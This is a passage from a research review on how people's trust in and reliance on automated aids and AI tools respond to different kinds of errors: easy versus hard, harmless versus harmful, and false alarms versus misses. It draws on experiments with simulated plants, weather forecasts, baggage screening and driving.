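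However, the standard errors in this analysis look too small. One comparison, between people who rarely follow AI and people who follow it closely, covers only those who had seen five easy errors, about a sixth of the sample. Its standard error rounds to 1 cent, the same as for the comparison of easy and hard errors across all 577 people. With so few people, it should be at least about twice as large. The calculation may have treated each person's eight bids as if they came from eight different people. If so, the true uncertainty could be almost three times as large as reported, and the 10-cent difference would be only borderline significant. The analysis was also exploratory and made 63 comparisons.

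### Alignment and clarity

Anthis and colleagues explain why difficulty mattered so little by distinguishing two properties of an aid's pattern of errors. *Alignment* is how well the pattern matches what the user expected. *Clarity* is how certain the user is about what the aid can and cannot do. Neither requires the aid to resemble a person. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, because it behaves as they expect.

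Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because people can generalise from a few examples when an aid behaves as they expect. Clarity can also come from long experience or from a pattern that is easy to see. In the diagram experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams were poorly aligned with people's expectations, but this pattern was probably about as clear as a pattern of failures on the most complex diagrams. If use depends mainly on expected performance and clarity, the two patterns should lead to similar bids.

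The same reasoning suggests that a screener could work well with software that missed every knife lying on top of the clothes but found all the others. She would find the misses odd, but she would know which bags to check herself. Software that missed just as many knives in no discernible pattern would be harder to use, even if each miss were understandable.

Anthis and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing their results, so it needs a test. To test it, they suggest linking errors to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or making errors occur at random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce use more than an unexpected one. Bids on individual diagrams from the existing experiment could provide an early check, because people who had understood the pattern should have bid less on the kind of diagram on which they had seen errors.

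### Trust and reliance in a snowfall task

Anthis and colleagues also suggest that errors on easy tasks may change what people believe about a tool without changing what they will pay for it. Other researchers have found gaps between stated trust and reliance, but sometimes it is reliance that changes while stated trust stays the same.

*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) describes two experiments, with 208 and 163 students. The students decided whether to close a school, which was the right decision if at least six inches of snow fell. An automated service forecast the snowfall, and following its forecasts led to the right decision in either 70 or 90 per cent of cases. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after each forecast, again after learning how much snow had fallen, and once more after each block of ten forecasts. Short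 measured reliance as the share of decisions that matched the forecast.

In one of the two blocks, students also saw raw data such as temperature, humidity and the path of the storm. In the first experiment, these data always matched the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong, as if the weather had changed unexpectedly. In the second, they matched the snow that actually fell, so a wrong forecast meant that the service had miscalculated, and an attentive student could catch the mistake.

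| | Trust after each forecast | Trust at the end of the block | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: higher reliability | No clear change | Rose | Rose |
| Experiment 1: raw data added | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
| Experiment 2: higher reliability | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Experiment 2: raw data added | Rose | Rose | Fell |

In the first experiment, adding raw data raised the trust students reported after each forecast but did not change their reliance, which is consistent with the claim about ratings and behaviour. When the service was more reliable, students followed it more often, although their trust after each forecast hardly differed. In the second experiment, raw data raised trust but lowered reliance, mainly when the service was only 70 per cent reliable.

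That last result may be because students trusted a service more for showing its data, then used the data to overrule its forecasts. They would then have been rating their trust in the whole service, while reliance measured only their agreement with its forecasts. Overruling the forecasts did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, though, and several students said that the data confused them.

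Reliance also depended heavily on how far the forecast was from the six-inch threshold. Students were much more likely to follow a forecast of one inch or nine inches than one of six, where a small error would change the right decision. Distance from the threshold explained 31 per cent of the variation in reliance in the first experiment and 42 per cent in the second, but only 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in trust after each forecast. People can thus hold a fairly stable opinion of an aid and still follow it in some cases but not others.

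Short's experiments do not compare errors on easy tasks with errors on hard ones. Every forecast that pointed to the wrong decision was off by two inches and close to the threshold, where students already had reason to doubt it.

### How closely behaviour follows trust

Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between how much people trust automation and how much they rely on it was quite low. Greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised reliance. Short's students fit the second finding in one respect. They followed the 70 per cent reliable service more than 80 per cent of the time, so their reliance had little room to rise when the service was better.

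Because trust ratings change faster than behaviour after an error, it can look as if only the ratings change. If an error affects behaviour half as strongly as it affects ratings, and the two measures are equally noisy, an experimenter needs about four times as many participants to detect the change in behaviour. A study with just enough participants to detect a drop in trust will often find no significant drop in use, even when use has fallen.

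People also follow an aid they trust little when they are unsure of themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot and saw the right answer after each conversation. On the first four questions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

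| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Rated likelihood of following its advice (1 to 7) | Students who adopted its answer on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

Students rated the chatbot that had always been wrong as a poor source of advice for a real situation, yet most of them adopted its next answer. That answer was to the fifth question, on which they had felt particularly unsure, so they had little confidence in an answer of their own. But the ratings and the behaviour put the three chatbots in the same order, which suggests that students' opinion of a chatbot did affect whether they followed it.

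The design also avoids a common problem in measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that a count of how often people agree with an AI includes cases in which they would have reached the same answer anyway. On the last question, the chatbot always opposed the student's first answer, so students who agreed with it had changed their minds.

Correlations within a single study can be hard to interpret. For example, *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a moderate correlation of .425 between people's trust in the AI and how often they followed its advice, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Yet the correlations it gives for the separate explanation conditions are all negative. Unless those signs are a mistake, the positive figure came from differences between the groups, not from more trusting people within each group following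 the AI more.

Reasons unrelated to accuracy can keep people using an aid they distrust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students criticised AI for invented facts and weak mathematics but still relied on it, partly because asking it involved fewer social barriers than asking a human expert. For such users, another mistake on an easy task might confirm their low opinion of the aid without changing how they use it.

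In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had people play a game in which an aid suggested places to drill. The aid's accuracy affected how players used its suggestions more than it affected their stated willingness to accept such an aid. Players seem to have adjusted to the aid's quality without being fully aware of it.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explain part of the gap by separating doubt, checking and reliance. A person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error, and use it in either case. Their review found that researchers nearly always measure reliance but seldom measure doubt or checking. A mistake on an easy task could therefore lead people to doubt or check answers more, even if the experiment finds no change in use.

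The parenting chatbot is the clearest case in which a mistake that looked senseless to people changed their behaviour. Participants in that experiment had an attractive alternative, the parenting articles, whereas people who declined to pay for the diagram tool had no other way to earn the 50 cents. The share of participants who chose the chatbot differed by 10 percentage points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. In the diagram experiment, an effect of that size would have been 3 or 4 cents, near the largest effect consistent with the bids.

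## Whether an error that does no harm still reduces trust

Experiments suggest that an error that does no harm still reduces most people's trust in an automated aid, but by less than a harmful error would. Suppose an airport screener catches a knife that her software missed. If she judged the software only by results, she would lose no trust in it, because the airport is as safe as if the software had found the knife. She would lose as much trust as if the knife had reached a plane if she judged the software only by its ability.

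### Faults that did not reduce output

*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that harmless errors reduce trust. In two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, "any sign of incompetence" in the automation significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it had no effect on the system's overall performance.

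Jieun Lee (2020) describes the task and reports two reruns of it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moved raw milk from a main vat to a heater, and a valve then directed the milk according to its temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius went to the output vat. Cooler milk returned to the main vat, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Operators controlled the heater by hand but could leave the pump to an automatic controller.

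Muir and Moray introduced faults into the pump's response to operators' requests for a new flow rate and into its display of the flow rate. The response and the display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount. In the reruns, the constant errors added 10 per cent, and the varying error in the pump's response was typically about 2 per cent in either direction.

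Faults like these need not spoil much milk. A wrong reading on the display does not change the flow, so it can only do damage if the operator acts on it. A small error in the flow changes the milk's temperature slightly, but the valve accepts anything within a range of 15 degrees. An operator who realises that the pump always delivers too much can ask for less. The faults cannot have lowered scores much in the original study, because the six operators averaged 97.3, according to Jieun Lee. A score of 100 would mean that all the milk leaving the main vat came out pasteurised.

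After each run, operators rated their trust by marking a 100-millimetre line in answer to questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" In the original study, trust was highest when the pump responded exactly, lower when its error was constant and lowest when the error varied. Trust ratings for the display followed the same order.

Distrust in one function of a component also reduced trust in another function of the same component. It did not spread to independent components, and operators' trust in the valve did not change significantly. After her software misses a knife, a screener might similarly start to doubt that it can detect guns, but still trust the walk-through metal detector.

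### What the reruns found

Jieun Lee analysed results from nine students in the first rerun and ten in the second, excluding those who had caused their plants to shut down by mismanaging the main vat. The table shows average trust and scores, both out of 100, for each type of fault.

| | Trust, first rerun | Score, first rerun | Trust, second rerun | Score, second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate display | 83.0 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 89.1 |
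| Display with constant error | 79.0 | 94.4 | 80.0 | 87.2 |
| Display with varying error | 74.9 | 92.8 | 74.7 | 86.1 |
| Exact pump response | 80.3 | 95.1 | 81.4 | 89.6 |
| Pump response with constant error | 76.3 | 90.8 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
| Pump response with varying error | 80.3 | 94.9 | 81.3 | 89.2 |

In both reruns, a display with a varying error reduced trust by 8 or 9 points. The effect on trust was just significant each time (p = .04), while the effect on scores was not significant. This supports Muir and Moray's finding, but the second rerun supports it less strongly than the table suggests, because the thesis also gives averages of 88.3 and 84.2 for that comparison. These imply a loss of only about 4 points and do not match the table.

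The constant error in the pump's response had the opposite pattern of significance. It reduced scores by 4 points in the first rerun and 6 in the second, and the pump's response significantly affected scores both times. Trust fell by about as many points, but that effect was not significant. An effect on trust could have been missed with so few operators, but the result suggests that they did not base their trust on output alone. The correlation between trust and score was .18 in the first rerun and .36 in the second, so scores accounted for about 3 and 13 per cent of the variation in trust.

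In the second rerun, a varying error in the display reduced trust in the pump's response to commands from 80.8 to 69.0, although the display did not affect that response. This also seems to confirm that distrust spreads within a component, but the operators may instead have been unsure which function was faulty. They depended on the display to see what the pump was doing, so an erratic reading would look much like an erratic pump. Nine of the 12 students in the first rerun knew that there were errors but could not tell the two types of fault apart.

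The same confusion makes the display fault less obviously harmless to the operator. She may believe that the pump is out of control and that she has been lucky so far, even though the experimenter knows that the milk is flowing as it should.

### Trust after each piece of advice

Muir and Moray's operators rated their trust in a pump after working with it for a whole run. Other researchers have measured how trust changes after a single piece of advice, which lets them compare harmless errors with harmful ones.

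Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, compare two imaginary patients, Mark and Brian, who have the same symptoms. A clinical decision system wrongly concludes that both are at very low risk of colon cancer and do not need a colonoscopy. Mark is a hypochondriac with full insurance, so he has one anyway, and it saves his life. Brian cannot afford one and soon finds out that he has cancer. The system gave both men the same bad advice, but Brian's outcome seems a better reason to distrust it.

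Someone who judges the system more harshly in Brian's case shows outcome bias, which means judging advice by its outcome instead of its quality. Psychologists have found this bias in people's judgements of medical decisions, gambles and football players' performance.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a contrast effect, in which seeing one thing unintentionally changes how a person judges another thing she sees at the same time or just afterward. For example, an interviewer may rate a job candidate more highly after seeing two weak ones. A person using a decision aid can compare its advice with her own answer, so wrong advice may seem worse if she had the right answer on her own.

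The 75 participants first saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they recognised. An automated aid then recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

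There were only two pictures, so participants could always work out whether the aid had been right. The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
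| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |

Trust fell by 3.7 points (p < .001) even when the error was harmless because participants had the right answer and ignored the aid's bad advice. When they gave up a right answer to follow the aid, trust fell by 5.0 points, so a harmless error reduced trust about three-quarters as much as a harmful one. The difference between the two losses was significant (p = .01) but fairly small, at 0.36 standard deviations.

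The results also gave some evidence of a contrast effect. Correct advice raised trust more when participants' first answer was wrong than when it was right (1.9 points versus 1.2, p < .001). Wrong advice that led to a wrong final answer reduced trust more when their first answer was right, but this difference was only marginally significant (5.0 points versus 4.2, p = .07).

These two effects work against each other when a screener catches a knife that her software missed. The good result makes her more forgiving of the software, but she got that result by doing what the software could not, which makes it look worse.

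Whether an error did harm depended on what participants chose to do, which weakens the comparison between harmless and harmful errors. People are more likely to follow an aid they trust, so those who gave up a right answer to follow it may have had more trust to lose. Unlike those who kept their answer, they had also been misled, and they may have resented the aid for that, apart from any disappointment at the result. Outcome bias may therefore account for only part of the 1.3-point difference.

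Yang and colleagues also found that errors reduced trust more than correct advice raised it. When participants were right throughout, agreement from the aid raised trust by only 1.2 points, so it took about three such trials to make up for one harmless error. If those averages stayed the same, trust would decline in an aid that was right less than about three-quarters of the time, even if all its errors were harmless:

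3.7 ÷ (3.7 + 1.2) = 0.76

This is only a rough guide, because trust tends to settle as people gain experience with an aid. But it fits the ratings after the last trial, which averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the one right 80 per cent of the time and 82 for the one right 90 per cent.

### An aid that checks people's work

*Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction* reports similar results from an experiment on mental rotation. In each of 60 trials, 35 university students looked at a reference image and picked the matching image from five choices. They then saw the aid's prediction and gave a final answer. Trust fell more when the final answer was wrong, whatever the student's first answer and the aid's prediction had been.

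In this experiment, students even penalised correct advice when their final answer was wrong. This is a clearer example of outcome bias than a harsher reaction to bad advice, because the advice was correct. In Yang and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants' trust rose after correct advice whether the final answer was right or wrong, and the two increases did not differ significantly.

The mental-rotation experiment was designed to study aids that check what a person has already done. In its example, a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong pills, and software scans the bottle and reports that they are correct. Trust fell most after such false reassurance. The second-largest fall came when the student's first answer was right and the aid's prediction was wrong.

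The large loss of trust after false reassurance may partly reflect the bad results that usually follow, though false reassurance may also be especially damaging in itself. People who have made a mistake have little reason to correct it when the aid agrees with them. Only one of Yang's 75 participants ever did so, and in the mental-rotation experiment the students' final answers were worst after false reassurance.

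### Whether any harmless error costs no trust

The findings on outcome bias are consistent with Muir and Moray, who found that trust fell after faults that did not affect performance. Yang and colleagues found that trust also fell after errors that ended well, by 3.7 points compared with 5.0 after errors that did not. Only an experiment in which people noticed a harmless error and kept all their trust would contradict the older finding.

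A few results come close to answering whether a harmless error reduces trust. In the reruns of the pasteurisation task, the varying error in the pump's response reduced neither scores nor trust, but many operators probably did not notice it. The plant's default flow was 20 litres per second, so a typical error was only about 0.4 litres per second. A varying error did reduce trust in the original study, where Jieun Lee suspects that the flow rates were higher and the faults easier to recognise.

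In their image classification experiment, Freel and colleagues also found no measurable loss of trust after a minor false alarm. But a fall of 3.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100 equals only about 0.15 points on their scale from 1 to 5, and their groups of about 23 people were too small to detect that reliably.

In *Do Mistakes Matter?*, people's ratings of a bathing robot fell at first, then recovered while the robot kept making mistakes. This suggests that a harmless error can reduce trust initially but stop doing so once people are used to it.

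There is no good evidence that people keep all their trust in an aid after noticing a harmless error, but it is less certain how much they lose and for how long. Yang and colleagues asked for a rating seconds after each error, when the reaction was fresh, and having to give 40 ratings may have encouraged participants to change them. The faults in Muir and Moray's study lasted for whole runs, so the operators were rating a pump that was still faulty.

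Whether a harmless error appears to reduce trust may also depend on what the questionnaire asks. Lee and See report that when Lee and Moray asked about different aspects of trust in 1992, the plant's output mainly affected ratings of how well the automation performed, while the presence of a fault most affected ratings of the process behind that performance. The effect of a harmless error should therefore be easier to detect with questions about how an aid works than with questions about its results.

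### What a harmless error reveals about an aid

A visible error can be evidence of poor ability whatever happens afterwards. Suppose that good software misses 5 per cent of the knives that lie in plain view and poor software misses 20 per cent. A screener who has just started using her software thinks that it is equally likely to be good or poor. After it misses a knife, the chance that it is good falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent:

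0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20

Now suppose that she catches 90 per cent of the knives that the software misses, whichever kind it is. The chance of a miss that she catches is 4.5 per cent with good software and 18 per cent with poor software, and the answer is the same:

0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.18) = 0.20

When a screener catches a knife that the software missed, she prevents the harm herself. The lack of harm is therefore not evidence of how good the software is. If she thinks better of the software because she caught the knife, she is giving it credit for her own work.

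The same applies when luck prevents the harm. Suppose the software and the screener both miss a knife, but the passenger remembers that it is in her bag and hands it to staff. A more forgetful passenger would have carried it onto the plane, though the software's error would have been the same. Neither the memory task nor the mental-rotation task isolates the effect of luck, because in both, participants' own choices determined whether the final answer was right. An experimenter could test this effect by having everyone follow the same bad advice and then randomly determining whether it causes harm.

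Discounting an error is more reasonable when the faulty function does not affect the result. If the software draws a box around a kitchen knife but labels it a dagger, the screener will still search the bag, so the wrong label does not make the software less useful for stopping knives. The screener should still consider whether the label and the box come from the same part of the program, because if they do, the wrong label may be a sign of a fault that will matter later. Muir and Moray's operators seem to have reasoned in a similar way, since their distrust spread within a component but not beyond it.

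Discounting harmless errors also makes sense if good aids' errors tend to be harmless and poor aids' errors tend to be harmful. Suppose that out of every 100 knives, good software misses four blunt butter knives and one dangerous knife, while poor software misses eight butter knives and 12 dangerous ones. If the screener again starts out thinking her software is equally likely to be good or poor, the type of knife it misses should now affect her judgment of the software.

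| Knife missed | Chance that the software is good |
|---|---|
| Butter knife | 4 ÷ (4 + 8) = 33% |
| Dangerous knife | 1 ÷ (1 + 12) = 8% |

If baggage-screening software misses a butter knife in one bag and a more dangerous item in another, both misses should lower the screener's trust in it. Missing the butter knife should lower it less, because good software is better at avoiding dangerous errors. Judging the two misses differently is not outcome bias, since the harm depends on what the software missed and not on what the screener or the passenger did next.

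Trust can also recover when a fault is constant. Lee and See note that trust declines only until operators understand the fault and learn to accommodate it. The operators' renewed trust is justified as long as the fault stays the same.

Losing some trust after a harmless error can be useful when the error was harmless only because someone caught it. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. A baggage screener who trusts the software just as much after catching knives it missed may gradually stop looking for them, and the software's next miss may then do harm. But Muir and Moray also found that operators tended to reject automation they distrusted and do the work by hand, so too much distrust could leave the screener without the software's help on difficult bags.

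## Whether false alarms cost more trust than misses

People who hear too many false alarms may stop responding even to true alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and many expect false alarms to damage trust more than misses do. Several experiments on how people respond to an aid support that expectation, but when people rate the aid, misses tend to lower the ratings more.

### How a threshold trades one error for the other

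If an airport's software draws a box on any bag whose threat score reaches a set threshold, raising the threshold reduces false alarms without improving the software. It removes the boxes from some harmless bags, but also from some bags with knives.

The table shows one aid at two thresholds, for 1,000 bags, 100 of which contain a knife. The percentages of knives and harmless bags marked come from *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014), which compared four thresholds in a different task.

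| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Knives marked | 91 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Knives missed | 9 | 33 |
| Harmless bags marked | 135 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Total errors | 144 | 60 |
| Right when it marks a bag | 91 of 226 (40%) | 67 of 94 (71%) |
| Right when it marks nothing | 765 of 774 (99%) | 873 of 906 (96%) |

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, distinguishes the position of the threshold from the aid's ability to tell knives from harmless objects. It measures that ability with a quantity called d′:

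d′ = z(share of knives marked) − z(share of harmless bags marked)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is 1.34 + 1.04 = 2.38 at the low threshold and 0.44 + 1.88 = 2.32 at the high threshold. The aid's ability is therefore nearly the same at both, and the high threshold produces fewer errors only because knives are rare. If half the bags contained a knife, the low threshold would produce 120 errors and the high threshold 180.

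An experimenter who compares two thresholds may therefore also be comparing two levels of reliability. To keep reliability constant, she has to set the numbers of false alarms and misses directly.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no action while it is silent. Because "reliance" also has a broader meaning, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

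Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that compliance should depend on how often an alarm is right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. A screener should therefore doubt the boxes more when the threshold is low and the unmarked bags more when it is high.

False alarms should therefore make people less likely to comply with alarms, and misses should make them less likely to rely on silence. If people behaved exactly this way, neither error would be worse in general. Which one seemed worse would depend on whether an experiment measured only responses to alarms or only behaviour during silence.

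### The case that false alarms are worse

The best-known evidence that false alarms do more damage than misses comes from *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), which appeared as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge, and had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and working out the safe range took some arithmetic.

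Eight students had no aid. Three other groups of eight had a recorded voice that warned them of failures. One group's aid was perfect, another's was prone to false alarms and the third's was prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were right on 60 per cent of the 80 trials, and students knew which kind of error to expect. One student in the miss-prone group tracked the target so poorly that the researchers excluded that student's results.

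| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct silences | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Students' accuracy (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to respond to a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to respond after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
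| Tracking error before any alarm | 131 | 98 | 243 | 182 |

The paper's text swaps the tracking errors that the table gives for no aid and the perfect aid. The table's order is probably right, because the paper also describes the perfect aid as the better of the two.

False alarms reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid. Misses did not slow the response to true alarms.

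More surprisingly, false alarms also seemed to make students rely less on the aid's silence. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked the target poorly even before an alarm sounded, which suggests they were looking at the gauge when they had no need to. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce both people's response to alarms and their reliance on silence, while misses reduce only their reliance on silence.

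However, students with this aid heard an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial began, so they had good reason to look at the gauge early and prepare to judge the alarm. Dixon and colleagues mention such preparation as a possible explanation but doubt it because the students still responded slowly. They found the same pattern on trials without a failure or an alarm, but the group had only eight of those, and students could not have known during the first 12 seconds that no alarm was coming.

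The students' decisions show less evidence that those whose aid was prone to false alarms distrusted its silence. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed that nothing was wrong on 92 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent for students with the perfect aid and 82 per cent for those whose aid was prone to misses.

Wiczorek and colleagues provide better evidence that false alarms affect how much people rely on an aid when it raises no alarm. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid appeared, the aid showed a red cue if it had found a 3 and a green cue if it had not. In one comparison, the green cue was right 90 per cent of the time for all students, but the red cue was right 95 per cent of the time for some and 75 per cent for others. Only the students with the more accurate red cue relied on the green cue.

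In the opposite comparison, the accuracy of the green cue did not significantly affect how students responded to the red one. This matches the asymmetry Dixon and colleagues reported. Each comparison involved only 30 students, though, so a small effect of misses on compliance could have gone unnoticed.

### Two separate responses in a flight simulator

Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, got a different result in a study of 88 people who did a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system. The system was prone to either false alarms or misses, and each person used it at 90 and 60 per cent reliability. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance on silence, while the miss rate did the reverse. Meyer's distinction predicts this pattern if people respond separately to alarms and silence.

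The researchers also tested whether trust explained these changes in behaviour, using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Trust ratings helped explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but the evidence suggested that they did not explain why misses reduced reliance on the aid's silence.

Chancey and colleagues argue that trust guides behaviour only when people face an obvious choice and something is at stake. An alarm presents an obvious choice, because the operator must respond to it or ignore it, but silence may not. For example, a baggage screener whose software misses knives may routinely look closely at every unmarked bag, without considering each time whether she trusts the software.

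False alarms may still have indirectly affected reliance on silence. Chancey's 2016 dissertation on the same experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, reports that false alarms affected both responses through a chain of parts of trust, starting with people's view of the system's performance. In separate tests of each part, people's view of how the system worked linked false alarms to reliance on silence, but only in the group with more at stake. The disagreement with Dixon and colleagues is therefore smaller than the main results suggest.

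### A scheduling assistant that missed meetings

Misses did more damage than false alarms in an experiment with office software. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built two versions of an assistant to find and highlight meeting requests in emails. Participants handled 20 emails with its help. Both versions were right about ten emails, but one made eight false alarms and two misses, while the other made two false alarms and eight misses.

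The 325 participants in the analysis rated the version with fewer false alarms lower than the version with fewer misses, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Participants put its accuracy at about 58 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the version with fewer misses, but both were right half the time. Their acceptance of it, measured by questions such as whether they would use or recommend it, averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.65 for the other version (p < .001 for both differences).

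Kocielnik and colleagues think the reason is that misses took more work to fix than false alarms. A user could ignore a mistaken highlight, but when the assistant missed a meeting request, she had to enter the date and time by hand.

The design made this difference larger. The miss-prone version came with 13 real meeting requests and the version prone to false alarms came with seven, so users of the miss-prone version had more meetings to arrange in total, as well as more to enter by hand.

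The question about accuracy may also have favoured the version with fewer misses. Its scale ran from "Never correctly detects meetings" to "Always correctly detects meeting". Someone who took this literally would ignore false alarms and judge each version by the share of real requests it found, which was 5 of 7 (71 per cent) for the version with fewer misses and 5 of 13 (38 per cent) for the other. The wording cannot easily explain the difference in acceptance, though, because the acceptance questions asked about usefulness and annoyance.

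### Pedestrians at a foggy junction

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, also report lower trust for misses, this time in automated driving. Thirty people sat in a simulator while the simulated car drove itself through fog to a junction. The car's system then reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or driving on. Each person had seven seconds to choose and rated their trust in the system after each of 16 trips.

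Trust averaged 3.57 out of 5 in "false alarm events", which were all trips with an empty junction, and 3.46 in "miss events", which were all trips with a pedestrian about to cross. These names are misleading because both groups include trips on which the system was right. The averages below, calculated from the paper's figures for each condition, are split by the three levels of reliability.

| System was right on | Empty junction | Pedestrian about to cross | Difference |
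|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of trips | 4.10 | 4.01 | 0.09 |
| 75% of trips | 3.48 | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| 50% of trips | 3.13 | 3.06 | 0.07 |

The difference was about as large when the system made no errors as when it was wrong half the time, but it should have grown as errors became more common if error type had caused it. People may instead have trusted the system slightly less whenever a pedestrian was present, whatever it reported.

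The printed test also contains a mistake, although what the test measures is a greater problem. Li and colleagues report an F of 2.844 for the effect of error type and call it significant, but they give the same F for another comparison with a p-value of .092. The averages and spread of the ratings imply an F of about 5, so the effect of error type was probably significant.

Several participants said in interviews that hitting a pedestrian seemed too severe a consequence, which supports the researchers' suggestion that misses seemed riskier than false alarms. But one pointed out that braking for no reason on a real road could cause a rear-end collision.

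### Equal costs and unequal effort

If misses reduce trust more than false alarms only because they have worse consequences, the difference should disappear when both errors carry the same penalty. Sanchez tested this with his simulated farm vehicle. Drivers lost one acre whether they failed to avoid a deer the system had missed or swerved at a false alarm. In his second experiment, 60 younger and 60 older adults drove for an hour. The system made ten errors of one kind, then one of the other, so it was right 95 per cent of the time in both groups.

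Misses led to lower trust than false alarms did (F(1, 108) = 15.2). Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between drivers with the miss-prone system and those with the false-alarm-prone one, so drivers do not seem to have trusted the miss-prone system less because they thought it erred more often.

The effort of checking may explain the difference. While drivers held down the spacebar to check the road, they could not control a separate tracking task. With a system prone to false alarms, they needed to check only when an alarm sounded, which was about a quarter of the time. With a system prone to misses, they had reason to keep checking the other three-quarters of the time. Drivers in the miss group did check more overall, so their system's errors took up more of their attention, even though each uncaught error lost one acre in both groups.

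False alarms demanded more effort than misses in a 2004 experiment by Johnson, which Sanchez reviews. Participants had to take an extra step to check the aid's output when false alarms were common. Older adults gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability in that condition than when misses were common. Workload could therefore explain both this result and the opposite one in Sanchez's own experiment.

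Error type may have little effect on behaviour when checking takes almost no effort. In the experiment by Zuniga and colleagues, 60 students guided a virtual drill and clicked a button whenever they wanted to look at a hidden cart. A tone was meant to signal when the cart was full. Students responded to about 97 per cent of the tones, and neither this percentage nor the number of unprompted checks differed significantly between the four thresholds. The researchers attribute this to how little effort looking took. However, the program did not report misses, so students may not have known how many there were.

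Visibility is a weaker explanation for the ratings. Sanchez found lower trust after misses, even though false alarms are easier to notice and so should do more damage. Wiczorek and colleagues made both errors equally visible and told students the right answer after every trial, yet false alarms still had the wider effect on behaviour. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson found little difference between the two errors when both occurred on easy trials.

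The timing of errors affected trust more than their type did in Sanchez's experiment. Drivers who encountered all the errors in the second half-hour reported less trust than those who encountered them in the first half-hour or throughout. With the other factors set aside, timing explained about 30 per cent of the variation in trust and error type about 12 per cent. Sanchez used the same timings for both error types, so timing cannot explain the difference in trust between them. In an experiment without that control, a few late misses could lower trust more than early false alarms only because people remembered them better.

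### Ratings and responses

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms made students slower and less accurate, but did not ask them to rate their trust, so their results don't show whether false alarms lowered the students' opinion of the aid. In an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens, which Sanchez describes, participants controlled a simulated drone with an aid that was right 67 per cent of the time. They were worse at detecting failures when all the aid's errors were false alarms, but they rated its reliability lower when all its errors were misses.

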